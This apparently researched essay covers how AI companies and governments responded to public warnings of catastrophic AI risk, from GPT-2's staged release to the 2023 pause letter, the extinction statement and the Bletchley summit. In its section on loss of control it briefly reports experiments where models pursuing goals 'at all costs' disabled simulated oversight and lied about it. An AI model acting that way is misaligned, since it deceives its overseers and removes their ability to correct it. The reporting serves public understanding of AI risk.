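# How AI companies have responded on their own to warnings of catastrophic AI risk

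## What the warnings say and what one company can do about them

Since 2023, scientists, engineers and the heads of AI companies have signed public statements warning that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a catastrophe of comparable size. The best known, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. A more recent one, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has the signatures of 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most advanced systems. These statements don't bind anyone, but many of the signers run or work for the companies whose products worry them, and a company can act on a warning before a law requires it to.

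A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable at the time. The leading examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with its laboratory DeepMind. Few companies do this, mostly because of the expense. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

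### How a model comes into being, and where a company can hold back

A model is a neural network. Its billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers collect and clean a huge amount of text and other data, then run the network on it while an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the next stage, post-training, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't, alternating this with testing until they are satisfied with the results.

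Some tests measure whether the model has a dangerous skill, such as helping with a cyberattack. In others, a "red team" tries to get round the safeguards as an attacker would. Passing these tests is limited evidence of safety, because a model's behaviour in tests does not reliably predict its behaviour in use.

A company can use a finished model internally before anyone outside has seen it, including for AI research, where the model can write code and run experiments for the next model. If models came to do most of that work, each generation would help build a more capable one. This is called recursive self-improvement, and it is the main reason internal use matters as much as public release. Companies usually release a model by giving customers access through a website or programming interface while keeping the weights. Some developers publish the weights instead, and after that nobody can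 recall the model.

A company can hold back at several points. It can delay a training run or stop one midway. It can keep a finished model from its own researchers, or let them use it only for some purposes. It can give the model to a few chosen outsiders, or sell access without releasing the weights. The public can notice when an announced product doesn't appear, but can't easily see what a company does with a model internally, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts internal use among the least visible parts of the whole process.

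### The two dangers

Loss of control means that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system to have the ability to undermine oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and the opportunity to do so. Nobody has to intend harm for the tendency to arise. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned something other than what they meant to teach. This kind of error is harmless in a game, but the worry is that it could occur in a system that can also conceal it. There are early signs of this in the laboratory, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight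 and then made false statements about what they had done. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and some find the extreme outcomes implausible. The report judged that existing systems could not yet cause it, chiefly because they failed at long tasks. But the report's evidence ends before December 2025, and the length of task that AI agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months, so that judgement will go out of date quickly. By July 2026, the signed statement *Pacing the Frontier* said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

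The other danger is misuse, in which an obedient model helps a user who wants to do harm. Models can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. It is hard to establish how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining the materials, still stop such a person. The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-linked attackers already use AI in their operations. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open which side gains more.

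### What a company can do, from cheap to costly

Signing a warning statement is the easiest response for a company because it doesn't have to change its plans, although critics can later quote the signature against it. A statement can create common knowledge by showing people who were privately worried how many others are worried too, which was one of the Center for AI Safety's stated aims in 2023.

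A voluntary commitment is a public promise, often made to a government, that no law enforces. A company may need staff and money to keep it. Breaking it damages the company's reputation, but only if the wording is exact enough for people to tell that it was broken.

Companies also publish frontier safety policies, which are their rules for handling catastrophic risk from their own models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. These policies usually centre on an if-then commitment: if a model shows a specified dangerous capability, the company must have specified safeguards in place before work continues. The capability level that triggers this commitment is called the capability threshold. A policy places almost no burden on the company until a model reaches the threshold. The burden could then become very large, and the company can change its own policy.

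A company that withholds a finished model gives up income after already paying for the training. Withholding is a fairly good defence against misuse, because an attacker needs access to a model to use it, but a poor one against loss of control if the company's own engineers keep using the model every day.

A company gives up the most when it delays or stops training. It risks its lead, meaning the time by which it is ahead of the next developer, and its expensive chips sit idle or do less valuable work. Safety research may suffer too. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in early 2023, argued that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If so, a developer that stops early loses some of the research that the pause was meant to make room for. A milder option is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that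 safety work can keep up.

A company practices unilateral restraint when it limits what it trains, uses or releases without a legal duty to do so and without waiting for its rivals. A firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful firm. It bears the whole loss from the delay, while everyone shares the benefit, a somewhat smaller chance of catastrophe. That benefit may be small if a rival reaches the same capability a few months later with fewer precautions, though whether this justifies carrying on is disputed. Governments that see AI as a matter of national strength face a similar problem. *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signers see this from the inside, describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

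Rivals that agreed to hold back a product would share the cost, but they might be breaking antitrust law. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety (Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). He had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, but Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said his company would not wait for one. Both remarks soon appeared in a lawsuit, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan 2026). Four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI agreed to slow AI, and they based their complaint on the companies' public statements.

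### A promise to stop competing: the OpenAI Charter

OpenAI proposed a way to handle rivalry in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

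In this unusual response to a race, the runner-up drops out and helps the leader, who then has less reason to hurry. This requires no treaty, and the leader does not have to trust a slower rival to stay slow.

But the promise lacks nearly everything that would make it testable. OpenAI would decide whether a rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious. Someone would have to estimate the rival's chance of success, probably without seeing its unreleased models, and OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements. The same document also says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence over how AGI affects society. A company that believes this will always have a reason to conclude that it should not step aside yet.

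OpenAI went on treating the clause as meaningful for some time. *Planning for AGI and beyond* mentions it alongside the cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but by then the company had also published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which does not repeat the promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds further. This is broader than the clause because it applies even if no rival is ahead, but it is weaker because it predicts cooperation without committing OpenAI to stop competing.

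### A model held back: GPT-2

The Charter clause applies only in a situation that may never arise in a recognisable form, but OpenAI did hold back GPT-2. This was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights), trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could write a coherent page on a familiar subject about half the time, and it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI announced that it would not release the trained model, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and generate spam on a large scale. It released a much smaller version and a technical paper instead. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped to found Anthropic, were among those who signed the announcement.

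OpenAI feared misuse with consequences well short of extinction. It also conceded in the announcement that other researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first and to allow some time for discussion. That same month the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that hinting at dangers without backing them up carried its own risks, whether or not withholding was right.

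In May OpenAI named its plan "staged release". The company would publish a family of models from smallest to largest, studying the effects of each before releasing the next. It released the version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied the larger models under private agreements. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's account of the process.

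By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One replicator, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Two master's students at Brown University published theirs. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the students had no earlier experience with language models and that the computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. They reasoned that withholding a model so easy to copy protected nobody, and that large models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text. OpenAI's restraint had relied on a lead over other groups, which lasted about six months. The dataset the students built was still in use years later. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) records about 1.2 million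 downloads in a single month of 2023.

Students could not do the same to a frontier model now, because it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A few wealthy competitors could, and they are who matter for the argument about acting alone.

Still, some developers followed OpenAI's example, although no agreement or law required it. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington withheld the larger versions of their text generator, GROVER, and Hugging Face decided against releasing a large model. Researchers also used the time to study GPT-2. In one group of readers, 72% found its articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector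 that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but had earlier estimated that a usable one would need at least 99.9%.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also cited a survey in which people rated the credibility of the model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. The press seemed to take the matter less seriously, judging by the headline of The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019).

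There is little evidence that the exercise was pointless. OpenAI had monitored public forums, where it was unlikely to find intelligence services or organised criminals at work. Its findings there give some support to EFF's complaint. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the early talk of misuse to media attention after the announcement, and the talk had declined by mid-May.

Developers still used staged release after GPT-2, and Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's 2019 study, revisited it in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). But a leak can cut the process short, a weakness that GPT-2 had not exposed. When Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, the weights leaked 12 days after the first hosted release.

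Altman said in April 2026 that GPT-2 had been "a misplaced worry", but one that led OpenAI to iterative deployment, which means releasing each new level of capability to the public so that society can adjust to it. This approach keeps the staged release used for GPT-2 but withholds much less. Altman's judgment of GPT-2 relies on hindsight. In February 2019 nobody had yet seen what people would do with such a model, and a non-profit laboratory with no product to sell lost little by waiting nine months to find out.

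## Spring 2023: two open letters and the companies' first answers

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. By the end of the month, thousands of people had signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, and its president is the physicist Max Tegmark.

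The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every important developer. If the companies could not arrange that quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Work on existing models could continue. During the pause, the companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out on the first day that the letter did not define a model's power or include a way to verify a pause. A few days later, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute suggested limiting the computation used in a training run.

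The signers took one of their arguments from OpenAI. A month earlier, the company had written in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the leading developers to agree to limit how fast they increased computing power. The signers replied, "We agree. That point is now."

By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had advised on the text. The signatories included Elon Musk, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, and Connor Leahy, the former student who had decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2 and now ran an AI company. A few researchers at DeepMind also signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. The institute removed some false signatures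 that people had added maliciously before it tightened its checks.

### How the companies answered

No frontier developer agreed to pause. When a podcast host asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, why he couldn't just email his engineers and tell them to stop, he answered, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*). He thought a pause could work only if governments were involved. On 10 May Google disclosed that its next-generation model, Gemini, was already in training.

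Microsoft's executives disliked the idea of a pause, even a joint one. Brad Smith, the company's president, did not expect anyone to stop. He told a conference that a pause "does nothing if everything pauses, including the world of regulation" (Capelouto 2023, *Microsoft president*), and wanted governments to move faster instead. Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer, told Fortune (2023) that he would prefer "an acceleration of research and development".

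OpenAI's answer was less clear. Altman said at an MIT event that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE (2023), though Business Insider also quotes him agreeing with "parts of the thrust". He pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months on safety between finishing GPT-4 and releasing it, which the company also said in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023). But the signers were asking for a delay before training. Testing a finished model before release can protect the public from a faulty product, though the company already has the model and can use it internally.

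Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, doubted that signing letters was an effective way to coordinate developers. In the same interview, published as SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*, she said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. By its own account, then, OpenAI would do roughly what the signers wanted for about as long as they wanted, but it declined to promise this. The company gave up nothing it had planned, and outsiders could not verify her statement or easily tell unilateral restraint from an ordinary gap between projects.

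A spokesman for Anthropic told Kahn it was "helpful that people are beginning to debate different approaches" to safety, but this statement did not commit the company to anything. About a week later, the press obtained a document Anthropic had prepared for investors. The company wanted to raise $5 billion over two years and spend about $1 billion building, within 18 months, a model ten times as powerful as any then available, according to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023). Anthropic also told investors it believed the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards.

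Musk incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in the month he signed. He acquired thousands of Nvidia processors for it and launched it in July (Fortune, 2023).

Six months after the letter, Gizmodo's *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI?* (2023) listed what the companies had released in the meantime, including speech and image recognition for OpenAI's GPT models. Those features are weak evidence of defiance, because the signers had exempted work on existing systems. Gemini is a better example. There had been no pause, but Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate one. He had wanted people to feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down, without fear of being called Luddites. This is a little hard to reconcile with the institute's FAQ of 31 March, which describes a pause by the racing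 companies as the "central hope". But he could fairly claim some success in making the question safer to ask. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits the letter with helping to normalize expressing deep fears about AI, and the US Senate was soon holding hearings.

### A sentence the chief executives could sign

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a statement that the heads of the leading laboratories did sign. It reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..."

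The statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He wanted people who agreed that the danger was serious to be able to sign even if they disagreed about its nature or the remedy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had criticised the March letter for asking too little, signed this one. He explained in Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* that the sentence "sounds true" both to someone who thinks the problem is more or less under control and to someone who expects AI to kill everyone by default. Because people with such different views could sign, readers can infer very little from a signature about how likely the signer thinks extinction is.

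More than 350 people signed at first, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely. Microsoft's Horvitz and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed. Meta was the most obvious absence, and the organisers pointed this out in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. Neither did Musk, although two co-founders of xAI later signed.

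The sentence doesn't specify who should do what. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, suspected that this was a large part of its appeal to the executives, because it left all their options open. The examples of Murati and Horvitz partly support this, since both had argued against the pause in April and could sign in May without changing their plans. Altman was more specific elsewhere. He had supported government licences for developers of the most advanced models, and a week earlier he and two colleagues had proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In both cases he was asking governments to restrain all developers rather than offering to restrain OpenAI.

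### Whether people who believe this should stop

Roose noted that it was unusual for executives to warn that a technology was gravely dangerous while "furiously racing" to build it before their competitors. The natural response is that they should stop building it if they believe what they signed.

Pichai had already given the main reply, which was that one company's pause achieves little if the others carry on. The Future of Life Institute partly agreed, saying it believed that the companies "themselves would like a pause" but felt pressure to keep up. It argued that a public commitment by all of them would remove that pressure.

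None of the four companies answered with a conditional pause pledge, which is a promise to stop or slow down if rivals do the same. Such a pledge would have required very little of them while their rivals kept going. The signers had proposed a pause that applied to everybody, and one would expect the companies to welcome it if rivalry were the only obstacle. But Smith and Horvitz objected even to a joint pause, and Anthropic was telling investors about the rewards of getting ahead. A company can want the lead for the sake of safety, as OpenAI's Charter had argued, but that is a separate argument from being unable to stop alone.

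The charge also depends on how large a risk the executives had in mind, which the May statement doesn't specify. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and expects great benefits from AI can call the risk a global priority and keep building without contradicting themselves.

Musk is easier to criticize because he had asked other people for something specific. Fortune reported that Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the rival company Inflection AI, said he looked "a little bit askance" at anyone who signed a call for a pause while speeding up his own work. Strictly speaking, a new company could have trained models for six months without coming near the GPT-4 limit, which is also why a pause would have suited a latecomer.

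Even where the executives can fairly be called hypocrites, their hypocrisy has no bearing on whether the danger is real. The warning also came from Bengio and Russell, who were university professors, and from Hinton, who had quit his job.

### Hype, and rules that shut out rivals

Some critics thought the warnings worked as advertising. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote that the March letter "further fuels A.I. hype" and would probably benefit the companies it was meant to regulate. Meyer made a similar point about the May statement, in which the companies' own executives vouched for the power of their technology.

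The institute replied that many leading scientists thought AI could be made as capable as the best humans, that several companies were openly trying to build such AI, and that existing systems could already do harm. It conceded that "perhaps we, and many others, are wrong".

Hype does little to explain why people signed. People outside the industry drafted the March letter, and the companies it supposedly advertised received it coolly. But Narayanan was predicting the effect of such warnings, and even a sincere one can raise a company's value. Anthropic's pitch to investors shows that developers did use predictions of extraordinary capability to raise money.

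A related suspicion is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Andrew Ng, who had founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI, called a government-imposed pause "anti-competitive". But a pause would not obviously have favoured OpenAI, because with AI systems capped at GPT-4's level, it would have had to wait while its rivals caught up.

The suspicion is more plausible for licensing, because a large company can afford lawyers and safety tests that a small one can't, so a licence may keep newcomers out. But Altman was talking about the largest and most advanced models, which few newcomers could afford to train anyway. The effect would depend largely on where a law set the threshold and who had to meet it, and in May 2023 there was no bill to examine. Critics repeated the accusation in 2026, when several chief executives called for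 a slower pace of AI development.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, objected to both texts. The institute had cited a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and others as evidence of AI's risks. Bender replied that the harms in that paper were about the concentration of power, oppression, and damage to the natural environment and to the supply of reliable information, and had never been about "too powerful A.I." In May she wrote that people should worry about what corporations were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. A *Nature* editorial took the same position, calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial.

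The organisers of both texts answered that society could deal with present and future harms together. The March letter does begin its list of dangers with propaganda and lost jobs. But the critics argued that attention is limited, and wanting to address both kinds of harm doesn't settle whether concern about one draws attention away from the other.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second, in May, had 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read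 nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated various outcomes, including whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

The table shows how much the average ratings of people who read the extinction headlines differed from the control group's. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

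| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
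| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Distraction should also have lowered the ratings for immediate harm, but most of these rose slightly or barely changed. The exception was a drop of 0.42 in how significant participants thought immediate harms would be. That drop narrowly missed significance after correction (adjusted P = 0.051) and still deserves attention, but the larger third study found no such drop. In every group of that study, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The paper's title is a bit stronger than these results justify, but Hoes and Gilardi are more careful in the text, where they report no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

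This is good evidence against a simple version of the objection, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or misinformation. It has less bearing on what Bender and the editors of *Nature* feared, because the participants read a few headlines once and could rate every harm highly, whereas legislatures have limited time and research funders have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, treats the effects on funding and on regulators' attention as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

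### Doubts about the risk itself

Roose reported in 2023 that some sceptics rejected the warnings because they thought the technology was still too immature to threaten anyone's existence. They worried more about short-term problems such as biased and incorrect answers. Narayanan expected models connected to other software to make mistakes that would cost people money or injure them. Doubts persisted among specialists. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent insisted that "the current approach does not lead to general AI at all". Another thought the worst misconception was that catastrophe would come from rogue AI rather than slow damage to society.

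The objection that the technology is immature has weakened as models have improved. A better objection, which Roose also raised, is that researchers who warned of disaster sometimes didn't explain how it would happen. Neither of the 2023 open letters explains how a more capable model would lead to human extinction. A long list of distinguished signatories can't replace that explanation, and neither can a survey of opinion. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction, but there was no record of similar events from which to calculate that figure.

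Neither side had much evidence, so the debate depended largely on who had to prove their case. The signers of the March letter wanted developers to build powerful systems "only once we are confident" that the risks would be manageable. Ng thought halting progress was a terrible idea when AI was already helping people in education and health care.

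## 2023 to 2024: how the warnings reached government agendas

Altman and Pichai both wanted governments to deal with the dangers of AI, rather than their own companies alone. By early November 2023, Britain had founded an institute to test AI models, President Joe Biden had ordered developers to report on their most powerful ones, and 28 countries had agreed that AI could do catastrophic harm. It is hard to tell how much of this the warnings caused, because ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, had brought AI to politicians' attention before the warning letters appeared.

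### The first reactions

The March letter made little impression on the White House at first. When a reporter asked about it, the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, did not say whether the administration wanted Congress to regulate AI (Fox News, *White House responds to concerns about AI development*). She laughed when the reporter asked whether everyone on Earth would die (Asher, 2023, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*). About a week after the letter, Biden told his science advisers that AI could help with disease and climate change but also carried risks for society, the economy and national security (VentureBeat, *Biden says U.S. must address potential risks of AI*).

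On 4 May Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of four American AI companies. The White House (2023) summary refers to "current and potential risks" to individuals, society and national security. Three weeks later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. According to their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Sunak had therefore discussed such threats at least six days before the Center for AI Safety published its sentence about extinction.

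Sunak shared that sentence online and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He told broadcasters that he wanted people to be reassured, and mentioned his meeting with the chief executives the week before (STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). On 31 May a reporter asked John Kirby, a spokesman for the US National Security Council, whether the council took the warning seriously. Kirby also mentioned an earlier meeting with chief executives, and said "we're taking this extremely seriously", according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023).

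The tone in Washington had changed since March, but other things had changed too. Harris had met with four executives in the meantime, two of them, Altman and Amodei, had signed the new warning, and a different official was answering. Biden also told graduates of the Air Force Academy that eight leading AI scientists had visited him in the Oval Office, and that some were very worried AI could "overtake human thinking and planning" (Washington Examiner). Private conversations like this one may have mattered as much as any public statement.

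British policy was still "pro-innovation" and light on rules on 31 May, according to Hayward's *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (2023). About a week later, the government announced that it would host the first global summit on AI risk. Sunak reportedly also planned to propose to Biden a London-based watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (Improve the News, *Britain to host first global AI safety summit*). But when an interviewer at a technology conference in June asked him whether there was an existential risk, he talked about jobs and misuse before turning to dangers that "some would call existential" (The Independent, *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*).

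On 12 June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that scientists and experts had called AI an existential threat. "We must take those warnings seriously," he said, but he added that they must not distract from the harm that online hate and lies were already doing. In *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he announced a high-level advisory body on AI and welcomed the idea of an AI agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but noted that only member states could create one. In July, Britain convened the Security Council's first debate on AI (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*).

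### One sentence, two policies

On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the whole extinction statement to the European Parliament. Sunak read it out on 26 October, a week before his summit. Von der Leyen (2023), in *2023 State of the Union Address*, urged the Parliament to adopt the EU's AI Act as soon as possible. But Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The statement was vague enough for rival chief executives to sign and for leaders to use when introducing opposite policies.

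Both leaders wanted an international scientific panel like the one on climate change. Sunak also announced an AI Safety Institute, which would examine new models for the government. At the time only the developers tested their models for safety, and he did not want to rely on them "marking their own homework". He told people not to lose sleep over extinction, which some experts thought would never happen. But he argued that leaders had a responsibility to act because so many of the biggest developers were warning of it.

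Biden's executive order, signed on 30 October, required developers to report to the government on very large models and share the results of their safety tests. The initial threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, considered biosecurity one of the few subjects on which this "broad, sprawling document" was specific (*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*). The order addressed loss of control as well as misuse, since its definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception.

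The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a non-binding declaration that recognised AI's "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". Companies said they would give governments early access to their models but offered few details. *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) described the progress as limited but meaningful.

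The new British institute grew out of a taskforce that had been working for four months. The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the institute would test models before and after release for risks ranging from bias to "humanity losing control of AI completely". The United States founded its own institute, and by November 2024 an international network of such institutes was meeting in San Francisco.

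Campaigners objected to the summit's priorities. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* contrasts the summit's "hypothetical futures" with workers in Kenya who earned $2 an hour or less labelling toxic text for ChatGPT. The institute's remit did include social harms. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, defends the narrow focus on the grounds that the UN, the G20 and others were already working on the wider issues. That is a fair defence of one summit, but it doesn't help the Kenyan workers much, since no comparable meeting of heads of government dealt with their situation.

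### How a problem gets onto the agenda

Political scientists use "agenda" to mean the short list of problems that officials or the public take seriously at a given time. A 1972 study by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw found that the news media had considerable influence over which issues people thought about, but much less over their opinions. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) reviews later work. In Sweden, issues that traditional news covered more came to seem more important to the public, though some American researchers doubt that this effect survives now that people choose among so many sources.

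How officials respond to an issue depends on how it is framed as well as how much attention it gets. A chatbot that writes essays can be seen as a problem for schools or as an early sign of machines that nobody will be able to control. An education ministry could handle the essays, but loss of control would be a matter for heads of government and their security advisers.

Even a well-framed problem may have to wait for what the political scientist John Kingdon called a "policy window", a short period in which the problem has attention, somebody has a solution ready, and the politics allow action. People who prepare solutions in advance and push them through when the window opens are "policy entrepreneurs". *When have warning shots led to international* applies these ideas to 2023. ChatGPT opened the window by gaining 100 million users in two months, and the signers of the open letters were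 among those who took advantage of it. On this account, the letters could still have affected what governments did, but they did not create the opportunity.

Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, has studied why some crises lead to effective governance and others don't, and names four factors: how people frame the event, who has legitimate authority, whether channels for coordination already exist, and whether the main actors' incentives line up. A testing institute did well on all four in 2023. Sunak could set one up without a new law, he had already raised AI with other leaders at the G7, and the companies could cooperate without giving up any product. A binding limit on training would have required legislation or a treaty and would have cost somebody money.

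### Whether the statement caused any of it

A statement causes a policy if, without the statement, the policy would have come later, in a different form or not at all. Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without the statement, so the evidence has to be indirect. It would help if officials changed a plan soon after 30 May, or if the decision-makers credited the statement in records they did not write for the public. The policy should also contain something that other possible causes can't explain.

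ChatGPT is the most important alternative explanation for the policies, because it probably prompted both them and the letters. If so, official action would have followed the letters even if no official had read them. By 4 May, Biden had been "extensively briefed on ChatGPT" and knew how it worked, Jean-Pierre told reporters (PBS's *White House holds news briefing as Biden plans to meet with Congress*).

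Some AI policies came before the warnings. The American Presidency Project reproduces reports of a 2022 US framework on AI threats and a February 2023 executive order against bias in AI. The table lists what was already under way alongside what officials did with the warnings.

| Official step | Under way before 30 May 2023 | Use of the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | £100 million for an AI taskforce, announced in April; Sunak's meeting with three chief executives | Sunak quoted the statement when announcing the institute |
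| EU AI Act | The Commission's proposal of April 2021 | Von der Leyen quoted the statement when urging adoption |
| US executive order | The 2022 framework, the February 2023 order and Harris's meeting | Kirby said the administration took the statement extremely seriously |
| UN advisory body | Plans for a Global Digital Compact | Guterres cited the warnings at the briefing where he announced the body |

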